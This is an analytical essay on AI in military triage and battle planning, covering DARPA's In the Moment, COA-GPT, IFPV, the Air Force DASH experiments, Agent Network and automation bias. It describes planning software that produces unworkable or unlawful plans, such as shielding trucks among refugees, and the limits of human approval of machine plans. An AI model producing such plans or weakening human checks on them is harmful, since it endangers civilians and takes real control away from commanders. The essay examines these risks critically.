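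RoboScout's software also calculates an evacuation priority for each patient, using statistics from real trauma cases. DARPA marked such priorities as correct or incorrect in the final, so the organisers must already have decided the right priority for each patient. A high score for prioritisation therefore shows that a system agreed with the organisers' rule as well as that it assessed patients accurately.

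### One robot and two casualties

Imagine that a robot can carry one person at a time and two soldiers need surgery. One has a chest wound and is in more immediate danger. He has a 30 per cent chance of surviving if he goes first and 5 per cent if he waits for the second trip. The other has an abdominal wound, and his chance is 90 per cent if he goes first and 50 per cent if he waits.

| | Chest wound first | Abdominal wound first |
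|---|---|---|
| Chest-wound soldier survives | 30% | 5% |
| Abdominal-wound soldier survives | 50% | 90% |
| Expected survivors | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Both survive | 15% | 4.5% |
| Neither survives | 35% | 9.5% |

The soldier with the chest wound goes first if the rule is to treat the most urgent casualty first. Under a rule that maximises expected survivors, the other man goes first, because waiting lowers his chance of survival by 40 percentage points, compared with 25 for the soldier with the chest wound.

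The usual argument for maximising survivors is that each life counts equally, so it is better to save more. A defender of urgency can answer that the soldier with the abdominal wound still has an even chance of surviving if he waits, while the other man would have almost none. Treating the most urgent case first also gives the best odds of bringing both men home alive. A commander who has promised to leave nobody behind might care more about that than about the average number of survivors.

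Better sensors can lead the two rules to the same result in a particular case. If a scan showed that the chest-wound soldier had a 60 per cent chance of surviving when taken first, he would go first under both rules. The order that maximises survivors changes once that chance exceeds 45 per cent, so a modest error in the estimate could mean that the robot takes the wrong man first.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle which rule to use. Suppose a robot has time either to take the most urgent casualty to a distant hospital or to take two others to a nearer aid post. Those it takes will certainly live, and those it leaves will certainly die. The robot should go to the hospital if the rule is to treat the most urgent casualty first, but to the aid post if the rule is to save the most lives. Someone still has to decide whether saving two people matters more than saving the one whose need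 is most urgent.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates facts from values in a similar way for a simpler decision, whether to refer a patient for emergency care. It combines the probability that the patient has an emergency with k, the number of unnecessary referrals that would be as bad as one missed emergency. Referral is the better choice when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + k). Two doctors may agree that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of an emergency but choose different values of k. The doctor who sets k at 9 has a threshold of 10 per cent and refers the patient, while the one who sets it at 3 has a threshold of 25 per cent and does not.

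The researchers asked language models for probabilities and recommendations in separate conversations. This let them use 1,248 variants of their cases to work out the cost ratio that a model's recommendations implied. They could then try to change that ratio by describing the priorities in ordinary words. A model given no such instruction still makes recommendations, so its users may be adopting a value judgement that nobody chose.

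Accuracy alone can hide that judgement. In one set of 576 variants, 64 were true emergencies, so software that never referred anybody would be right in 89 per cent of cases but miss every emergency.

### Copying a trusted decision-maker

If experts disagree about values, each user could delegate decisions to software that shares their own. DARPA has pursued this idea since 2022 in a programme called In the Moment, starting with triage in small military units. DARPA (2024) said it aimed to build algorithms that people trust to make difficult decisions independently. At the launch, DARPA (2022) said researchers would score how closely an algorithm matches a human decision-maker, and that this score should predict whether people trust the algorithm.

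The software needs a way to represent a person's values. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a 2024 paper funded by DARPA, introduced a triage dataset for studying whether language models can take on such preferences. The programme's evaluation team measured four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

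- merit focus, or how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far someone prioritises patients connected with their own military unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous
- search or stay, or how far someone would look for more casualties instead of treating those already found

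Participants first made triage decisions in written scenarios, which gave each of them a profile on these attributes. They then saw decisions made by software set to a profile close to their own, software set to a distant profile, and baseline software with no set profile. They rated their trust in each and chose which they would delegate to.

The results cover 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Participants trusted the software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When forced to choose, participants preferred the aligned software to the baseline 85 per cent of the time. Mild preferences could produce that figure, because a forced choice does not record how strongly someone prefers an option or whether they would rather delegate to neither.

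The early plan also included a human triage professional as a control. Defence Connect reported that evaluators would see decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm had made them. McVay and colleagues compare algorithms with one another, so their figures don't show that medics would choose the software over a colleague. Two of the eight researchers work for Kitware, a company that built aligned software for the programme, so an independent repetition would make the results more convincing.

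Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the project's second phase began in April 2025 and aims to delegate high-stakes decisions without a person in the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says this phase concerns cybersecurity. The evidence on triage therefore comes from scenarios and virtual reality, not from real patients ranked by the software.

### What Article 12 permits

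Trust in a ranking is also a poor guide to whether it is lawful. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (First Geneva Convention, 1949) allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. It also requires each side to care for the wounded in its power without discriminating against them on the basis of nationality or similar criteria. If a captured enemy has a more urgent wound than the medics' own comrade, they must treat the enemy first.

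Article 12 mentions the order of treatment but not who is evacuated first. Customary law fills much of that gap. One rule requires parties to search for, collect and evacuate the wounded without adverse distinction, and another permits only medical distinctions in their care, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and Sick Persons*.

Two attributes in the DARPA programme conflict with these rules if software uses them to rank patients. Merit focus could put an enemy soldier last because he started the attack, and affiliation focus could put a stranger behind a less badly hurt member of the medic's unit. Researchers can legitimately measure these tendencies in people, but an armed force that copied them into a working system would automate unlawful choices, even if its decisions closely matched those of a trusted medic.

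The force could fix both attributes at zero and align only the others. The experiment suggests that medics who favour their own unit might then trust the software less, but their commander would have to accept this, because the medics' preference for unlawful software doesn't justify supplying it.

Article 12 does not clearly favour either order in the worked case. Its reference to "urgent" reasons supports taking the chest-wound soldier first. But the likely benefit of surgery is also a medical reason, and medics can apply a rule that maximises survivors without considering nationality, rank or unit. The article is probably best read as limiting the reasons medics may use without prescribing a formula for combining them.

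A rule that favours soldiers who can return to duty is much harder to defend. It might put a soldier with a minor leg wound ahead of one with a chest wound, because the first could fight again next week. The rule uses recovery time, a medical fact, for a military purpose. It would also put captured enemies last, since they will not return to duty for the force that holds them.

The wording of Article 12 leaves little room for a commander to set priorities by arguing that having more soldiers fit to fight would protect the aid post and everyone in it. Under the article, a force that has to abandon its wounded must leave medical staff and supplies with them only as far as military considerations permit, but the sentence on treatment priority has no such exception.

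Treating a wounded medic first so that he can save others is harder to judge. The reason is still medical, but it concerns other patients' needs, and the text does not specify whose needs count. This reasoning would not justify treating a rifleman first merely because his return would strengthen the unit.

Software could favour soldiers who can soon return to duty even if nobody wrote such a rule. If developers train it on hospital records and define success as a quick return to the unit, it may learn to put lightly wounded soldiers first. Testers could look for this by changing only a casualty's nationality or expected return date and checking whether the casualty's priority changes.

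Unequal data can have a similar effect. *ATRACT* (2026) proposes a triage system that combines drones with wearable sensors, under human oversight. If only friendly soldiers wear the sensors, the software will have less data on a wounded enemy beside them. A rule that ranks people by the confirmed danger they are in could then rank him last, even though it doesn't use nationality. Sending a medic or drone to examine him before ranking anyone would reduce that risk.

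### A consistent machine or a clinician

The best argument for machine ranking is that software can apply the same rule to the first casualty and the fiftieth, while a tired medic may treat the loudest patient or a friend first. An armed force can also publish and test the rule before anyone is hurt, which it cannot do with a decision a medic will make under fire. Software can continuously monitor people who are waiting and move them up if they get worse.

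Consistency is dangerous when the rule or the estimate is wrong, because the same mistake affects every similar casualty. A clinician can feel for a pulse, ask what happened and notice a problem that the system's designers left out. If a conscious soldier asks for his friend to be taken first, a formula may have no input for that request, but a medic can judge whether the soldier understands the danger to himself.

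Current trials don't show whether experienced clinicians or software would better decide the order in which casualties are treated. RoboScout's result only compares medics with and without robots. A fair test would give clinicians and the software the same information about the same casualties, then compare the outcomes under a rule chosen in advance. Field tests with soldiers have begun, including a US Army challenge in Poland in May 2026, reported by DVIDS.

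Until there is such a comparison, it is more defensible for software to estimate the casualties' conditions and propose a priority order under a published rule, and for a clinician to decide whenever one can see or speak to them. A clinician who changes the order could briefly record why, so that a later reviewer can tell medical judgement from favouritism. A lone medic with many casualties may not have time to do this during treatment, and could record the reason after the last patient has left.

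## Generating and testing courses of action

Rescues compete with other tasks for the same vehicles, drones and escorts. Staff officers decide much of who gets what when they write the wider plan, so by the time an operator picks a route, the plan may already have fixed how many vehicles are available. Software can now draft such plans in seconds. Tests of this software mostly measure its speed and whether units could carry out its plans, but a commander needs to know much more before approving a plan.

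### How a staff makes a plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into mission analysis, the development of courses of action, the analysis of those options and a decision. In mission analysis, the staff establish what the order requires and what forces, time and limits they have. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground, assess what the enemy can do and predict the enemy's likely courses of action. The staff design their own options around those predictions, and Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction can therefore spoil every option.

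Suppose a brigade has to bring twelve wounded soldiers back across a river before dawn. The staff develop one plan that uses trucks over the only bridge and another that uses boats further downstream. They then apply the screening tests described earlier to check whether each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. The truck plan is feasible only if the bridge can bear the trucks' weight. A plan to bring back only the eight soldiers who can walk would not be suitable, and one that sent the same trucks ten minutes later would not be distinguishable from the truck plan. A plan that left one truck without a task would be incomplete.

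A computer can check the weight limit of a bridge or find a unit that has no orders. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on how much risk to the drivers the commander will accept to help the wounded, and a computer can only apply a limit that someone has already set.

In the war game, an officer plays the enemy, and the staff estimate how many of the twelve soldiers would get back alive.

| | Enemy watches the river | Enemy watches the bridge |
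|---|---|---|
| Trucks over the bridge | 11 | 4 |
| Boats downstream | 8 | 9 |

If intelligence officers put the chance that the enemy is watching the river at 80 per cent, the trucks would bring back 9.6 soldiers on average and the boats 8.2, so the staff would recommend the trucks. But the enemy may see trucks gathering near the bridge and move there, in which case the trucks would bring back only four soldiers. The boats would bring back at least eight whatever the enemy does. The trucks are the better choice only if the chance that the enemy is watching the river stays above 62.5 per cent after the preparations begin. A simulation in which the enemy never moves would leave out the risk that the preparations lower that chance.

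### What software does at each step

For mission analysis, Park and colleagues propose using a language model to interpret the written order and programs to analyse maps, images and other intelligence. They do not test this design. They note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature existing military systems are.

The oldest planning programs apply rules that experts wrote down. Officers can follow the reasoning, but the programs handle only situations the experts anticipated. An optimiser searches more widely by comparing many assignments of units to tasks and keeping the one that scores best on an objective function, such as total flight time. For example, one helicopter could reach a northern pickup point in 10 minutes or a southern one in 20, while a second would need 15 or 40. Sending the first to its nearest point leaves the second with a 40-minute flight, for a total of 50 minutes.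 The optimiser would swap them to bring the total down to 35, even if the casualty in the north could not survive the extra five minutes, unless someone had written that limit into the objective function.

Software can also learn to plan by playing a simulated battle repeatedly, but a new map or a different mix of units may require new training. Language models avoid this retraining because a planner can describe the new situation in words. However, they are weak at arithmetic and geometry. Huang and colleagues list typical faults in the plans these models produce, including conflicting actions, use of more resources than are available, and physically impossible movements. Developers therefore connect language models to a simulator, which plays out each plan and scores the result.

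### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built at the US Army Research Laboratory around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The user enters the mission, the terrain and a list of units with their positions, and the system adds short extracts from military doctrine. In one version, the model also receives an annotated satellite image. It returns a plan with a name, an explanation and one order for every friendly unit. Each order is either to attack a particular enemy unit or to move to a point and fight anything the unit meets. The user sees the plan as arrows on a map, asks for changes in ordinary language and approves the final version, which the system then simulates.

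The instructions also require the model to justify its own plan by explaining why it is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The prompt in the experiments asked for only one plan at a time, so there was no other plan to distinguish it from.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. COA-GPT drafted a plan within seconds, and a user could finalise it within a few minutes. Given only text and no human feedback, it scored higher on average than the best previous software for this scenario, which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, its best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

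COA-GPT had one disadvantage in that comparison: it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert directed units throughout the game. The researchers think this may explain why its plans lost more friendly units than any other method did.

Other features of the test helped the model. The enemy's ground units held fixed positions at the crossings, and its aviation unit flew a set patrol. The human feedback consisted of two prepared instructions, one of which told the model how to divide its forces between the enemy's two artillery units. Some of the improvement therefore came from a person who already knew the scenario. Each version's result rests on only five plans, each simulated ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, repeating a plan adds little information.

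The scoring system matters as much as the number of runs. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed still earned a net ten points, so a plan could score well while losing much of the force. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that rewarding only casualties and captured ground can repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

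### Splitting the work between agents

Huang and colleagues' system, IFPV, divides planning among several programs instead of asking one model for a complete plan. The Pathfinder proposes routes that avoid threats. The Analyst runs a quick simulation of each route to estimate its chance of success, likely losses and duration. The Planner then assigns tasks to the aircraft and coordinates their timing. The Validator checks the plan against fixed rules and sends any violation, such as a conflict over resources, back to the Planner for repair.

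The researchers report a mission success rate of 86 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when a language model wrote the plan in one step, a relative increase of 19.4 per cent. They also report 41.7 per cent lower "operational cost", which here means aircraft lost. Average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 per run. The measure does not include money, fuel or harm to civilians.

These figures come from a two-dimensional simulator in which bombers try to destroy a command centre while fighters escort them and attack the air defences. A weapon's chance of hitting falls with distance and is zero beyond its maximum range. When fighters hit an air-defence unit, it fires more slowly and less accurately for a while, which gives the bombers an opening. A run ends when the command centre or all the attacking aircraft are destroyed, or after 20 simulated seconds. The aircraft never revise their plan, which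 isolates the plan's quality, though real crews would change course under fire.

If each version was tested in the 100 runs the researchers specify, the true gain in success rate is plausibly between about 3 and 25 percentage points. That range accounts only for random variation within the simulator. All the experiments used the same basic battlefield at two levels of difficulty, so they don't show how the system would handle a river crossing or an evacuation.

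Removing one agent at a time showed which mattered most. Without the Pathfinder, which searches separately for good routes, success fell to 65 per cent, lower than for the single-step plans. The gain therefore depended heavily on that search, and adding more agents doesn't help by itself.

The 86 per cent figure also comes from tests against the simplest of three simulated opponents. Against the one that predicts where important aircraft will go, IFPV's plans succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The next best plans, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 49 per cent of the time but lost slightly fewer aircraft, so IFPV no longer had an advantage over its best rival in losses.

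Changing the simulated opponent can alter the success rate more than changing the planner. Plans written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded on the difficult map 65 per cent of the time against the simplest opponent and 53 per cent against the predictive one. When a general-purpose language model controlled the defences, the same plans succeeded every time. A commander given a plan's success rate therefore needs to know what kind of opponent the simulation used.

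Huang and colleagues also asked human experts and a language model to rank seven plans without seeing them simulated. The experts' order matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two, while the language model put only three plans in the right place. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experienced officers can spot a weak plan by reading it. The simulation ranked Plan 7 last because the plan flew into concentrated fire, yet elsewhere in the paper a Plan 7 has the highest success rate of seven plans against the same opponent. The paper does not make clear whether the two sets of plans are the same.

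Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tried to measure how much a plan suffers when the enemy has more replies to choose from. They generated 50 artificial scenarios, including humanitarian evacuations, and kept one friendly plan fixed in each. When the enemy had a single reply, the friendly side won 46 times. When the enemy generated eight replies and used the highest-scoring one, the friendly side won 41 times.

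The drop is small, partly because the benchmark scores each side's plan separately for effectiveness, cost and risk, then compares the two scores. The enemy therefore picks its best general plan, which may not be the one that exploits a particular weakness. In the river example, an enemy who moved to the bridge would do much more damage. The plans came from simple random sampling, not a language model, so the result is more about the testing method than any planning system.

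The researchers also found a fault in their own software. A setting meant to change how the scenario was described had no effect on the plans, so their first test wrongly suggested that the description made no difference. They discovered this because they had recorded the settings, plans and scores separately. In a military planning tool, the same kind of fault could cause the program to ignore an officer's new restriction without warning.

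### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known comparison of planning software with military staff comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each early DASH event lasted two weeks and focused on one of these choices. Companies and an Air Force team wrote software, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during operations, tried it in simulated fighting.

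The figures below come from Air Force officers and press releases.

| Event | Task | People without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend possible actions against a target | Not reported | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; best system 97% viable |
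| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | Not reported | Not reported |

The Air Force said the software in DASH-1 made no more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

### DASH-2 and unworkable options

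DASH-2 tested a narrow part of planning, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the Air Force, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than an operator could read in the time available. The release doesn't include how many differed enough to pass the "distinguishable" test. In their experiment, Vidra and colleagues discarded every candidate plan that another candidate matched or beat on every measure, which left on average only about two of every eight. If the same held for weapon matching, most of the 6,000 solutions would have added nothing to the commander's choice.

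Some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, gives an example in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. To notice the error, a reader would have to know how the sensor works and check the forecast. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, adds that the programs sometimes failed to recognise a message.

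Henley describes the software as being as accurate as people. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the estimate for its program after a single correction was above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 300 options would contain about 90 bad ones. The companies had only two weeks to write their programs, so the error rate is less surprising, but the test is also weak evidence of what a mature product could do.

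Accounts of the speed differ too. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in options per second. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. One operator said the task took about ten minutes without software. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent using the results, which would make it more useful to a commander, but none of these accounts explains why the figures differ.

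### How fair was the DASH-3 comparison?

DASH-3 came closer to full planning. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. In the result that attracted most attention, 97 per cent of the best machine system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human plans, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

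The first figure is for the best system, while the second describes human performance in general. The Air Force has not published results for the other systems or for the best human team. Picking the winner afterwards also inflates its score. If seven equally good systems each produced 30 plans, and each plan had a 90 per cent chance of being viable, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one system scored 97 per cent or more through luck. A fair comparison would put the best human team beside the best machine, or the average beside the average, and then retest the winning system on new problems.

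Ohlund acknowledged in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the conditions also favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most operators had worked in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, cyber operations and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators normally used classified networks and real performance data, but had only unclassified substitutes in the experiment.

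The people and the software both received about 20 pages of instructions and data beforehand. People forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, while the best software retained everything. This is an advantage in war, where staffs face unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the winning system had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its program could use. The reported time of under a minute apparently excludes that work. In a real emergency, someone would have to do it for each new set of orders, or the system would have to manage without it.

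Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither account identifies the judges, lists their criteria for viability or shows whether they knew which plans came from a machine. A plan in a neat standard format may look more complete than hurried notes. If the judges marked plans as invalid for missing details, some of the rejected human plans may have been workable but incompletely written up.

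Neither account gives the number of plans, but the percentages, rounded to whole numbers, could come from as few as 29 machine plans and 21 human ones. Even with so few plans, chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap if each plan were an independent trial. The plans may not have been independent, because one crew that misunderstood a problem could have produced several invalid plans for it. The choice of winner and the unfamiliar problems are stronger reasons to doubt the result.

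Neither account describes an enemy who saw the plan and reacted to it before the judges scored it. Without such an enemy in the test, the truck plan in the river example would count as viable, because the bridge is strong enough and the trucks can reach it in time. The simulation also lacked weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Cloud had exposed one of the errors in DASH-2, so the 97 per cent figure may be too high for a system that has to account for weather by itself.

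First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" that gave people a good place to start. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. DASH-3 gives good reason to think that software can quickly draft usable options from well-prepared data, but it doesn't show that the software plans better than an experienced staff working on a familiar problem.

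### Later rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an event called MASH, the multi-decision version of DASH. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one program recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting units needed. Programs from different companies exchanged data through a common interface.

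Errors can also accumulate when programs are linked. If each of the three programs were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91 per cent of the time. Over all 13 steps, at the same accuracy, the figure would fall to 67 per cent. A later program or a person might catch an earlier mistake, but if the first program misidentifies the problem, the others may produce a well-coordinated solution to the wrong one. The published accounts of MASH give no error rates that would show whether mistakes were caught or carried forward.

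The main speed figure from MASH comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Having one group of teams use the software in the first week and another in the second would separate the effect of the software from that of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared.

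The next round took place in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by the U.S. Air Force. A Space Force member led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, a useful test of whether software can detect that a previously acceptable plan no longer is. Ohlund said the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others choose, and would do so again. That could address the lack of an enemy in DASH-3. But the article gives no figures for speed or viability, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether the earlier results hold under these harder conditions.

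The Air Force Research Laboratory has collected data on the operators' performance and workload throughout the series. Its scientists are better placed than the companies to judge the tools, but they belong to the service that is developing them. If the Air Force published the problems, the plans and the judges' scores, outside researchers could check the result without access to a classified network.

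### Agent Network

While these experiments continued, the Pentagon began giving its commands similar software. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a project run by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir, whose software underlies the military's Maven Smart System, supplies the command-and-control foundation, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies technology for coordinating the agents.

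The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The software proposes options for them to choose from, but it also looks for developments that might call for a mission. COA-GPT, by contrast, starts only after an officer has described one. If Agent Network fails to flag a distress signal, or ranks it below a possible target, the commander may never see a rescue among the options.

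The announcement includes no error rate and no comparison with existing staffs. It says testing will be rigorous throughout development and fielding, which implies that some commands may use the system while testing continues. The DASH results don't supply the missing figures, because they concern different programs working on prepared scenarios. The most useful evidence would include the important events that the agents missed, which a test can't reveal if it scores only the options they produced.

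### Viable plans that are unwise or unlawful

"Viable" and "tactically valid" mean roughly that a plan would work. A commander also has to consider what it would prevent units from doing afterwards. The truck plan might bring back eleven soldiers but leave the brigade without transport for the next day's wounded. A plan can also reveal a hidden crossing that the brigade needs for a later attack. As with a route planner, someone has to enter these effects before the software can take them into account, and the staff may be keeping the attack secret even from most of their own people.

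An unlawful plan can score better than a lawful one. Suppose refugees cross the bridge every evening and the enemy doesn't fire while they are there. A program that maximizes the number of surviving soldiers might schedule the trucks to cross among the refugees. The plan would be feasible, suitable, distinguishable and complete, and the program would calculate that it saves more of the wounded. It would also use civilians to shield military vehicles, which the law of war forbids. The program would reject the plan only if its rules covered this case or its objective function counted the danger to the refugees.

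DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors that battle managers consider when they choose a weapon, so the DASH judges may have taken it into account. But the published results do not separate legal faults from practical ones. Two systems could both score 97 per cent even if one's invalid plans failed only for lack of fuel and the other's endangered a village.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts language models in charge of countries in a simulated conflict and assesses the legal risk and moral harm in their decisions. It uses general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, on the grounds that all three companies have US defence contracts and that retraining may not remove harmful tendencies. Such tests can reveal a tendency to choose unlawful actions, but they can't certify a particular planning tool, because it may use different instructions,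 data and restrictions.

Developers can also bar some unlawful plans in advance, much as they can bar a route planner from certain roads. It is harder to write such a rule for the case of the refugees on the bridge, because the developers would have to foresee that the program might treat a crowd as protection. A legal adviser reading the finished plan would probably notice at once that the trucks and the refugees were due at the same time, but only if the plan showed both.

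## Can a person check the machine's plan

The usual safeguard for planning software is an officer who approves each plan before any unit acts on it. To stop a bad plan, that officer needs time to examine it, information from a source other than the software, the skill to recognise its faults, and the authority to reject it.

Any of these can be missing. Suppose software recommends that the brigade in the river example send trucks over the bridge to fetch the twelve wounded soldiers. With two minutes to decide, an officer can see that every truck has an order but can't ask the engineers whether shelling has weakened the bridge. Checking the bridge's weight limit on the map won't help if the software took it from the same map. An officer who has never moved a convoy at night may not realise that trucks gathering near a bridge attract attention. Even an officer who notices all these problems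 may approve the plan if headquarters wants an answer now and nobody has prepared an alternative.

Official language can hide these gaps. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the rules required "positive human control" over the system. But nobody clearly defined the term, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

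### Six thousand options and a shortlist

One program produced about 6,000 solutions in an hour of the DASH-2 experiment. At one minute each, a person would need 100 hours to read them. Staffs therefore see a shortlist, and the rule that ranks the options largely determines the choice. If the software shows three options out of 300, it has discarded 99 per cent of them before the officer starts reading.

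Suppose the brigade's software generates 300 plans, some with trucks and some with boats, that differ mainly in departure times and the order of vehicles. It ranks them by the average number of soldiers they would bring back, which favours trucks, so the top three all use trucks. The officer might reject the first, accept the second and feel that they had made a real choice. But if the software ranked the same plans by their worst outcome, which favours boats, the top three would all use boats, even though nothing about the river had changed.

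Annett argues that because software filters information and ranks options, people have to influence the whole process rather than rely on one approval. For a planning staff, this could mean that the commander approves the ranking rule before the operation and someone regularly reads a few of the discarded plans. At one minute per plan, reading ten a day would take ten minutes.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that targeting software increases the number of lawful targets that forces can find and attack. Checking each recommendation more carefully would not limit that total, so someone would have to review it separately.

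### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or they may fail to act because the machine did not alert them. Most of the military evidence concerns the first.

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

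People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. When advice on a two-way choice is right or wrong at random, it contradicts about half of first answers, so a 25 per cent rate suggests that people changed their answer about half the time when the AI disagreed with them.

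These results don't measure bias directly, because half of the advice was correct and people were sometimes right to follow it. They do suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more, which is a reason to test officers after a short introductory course instead of assuming it has made them careful. But the study compared different people, so it doesn't show how a course would change any one person. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

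Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could spot wrong advice by looking carefully at the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

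The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the public, but the reason is uncertain. They had military training and a practice score of 77 per cent, against 52 per cent for the public, although they were still harder to mislead after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. The "tested" adviser was wrong just as often, so the label carried no information in the experiment, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. An officer who relies on such a label in the field needs to know whether the tests included the conditions the unit now faces.

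Neither experiment could measure the second form of automation bias, because participants could only change an answer after receiving advice. This gap is serious because planning software can also fail by leaving a rescue off the list, as in the Agent Network example.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military example of misplaced trust is the Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews can use the system in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. According to Hawley, two of its 11 engagements during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three men who died: Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

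Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) dates the loss of the Tornado to 23 March. The system had classified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. To give people a second look, commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone had made a launcher ready.

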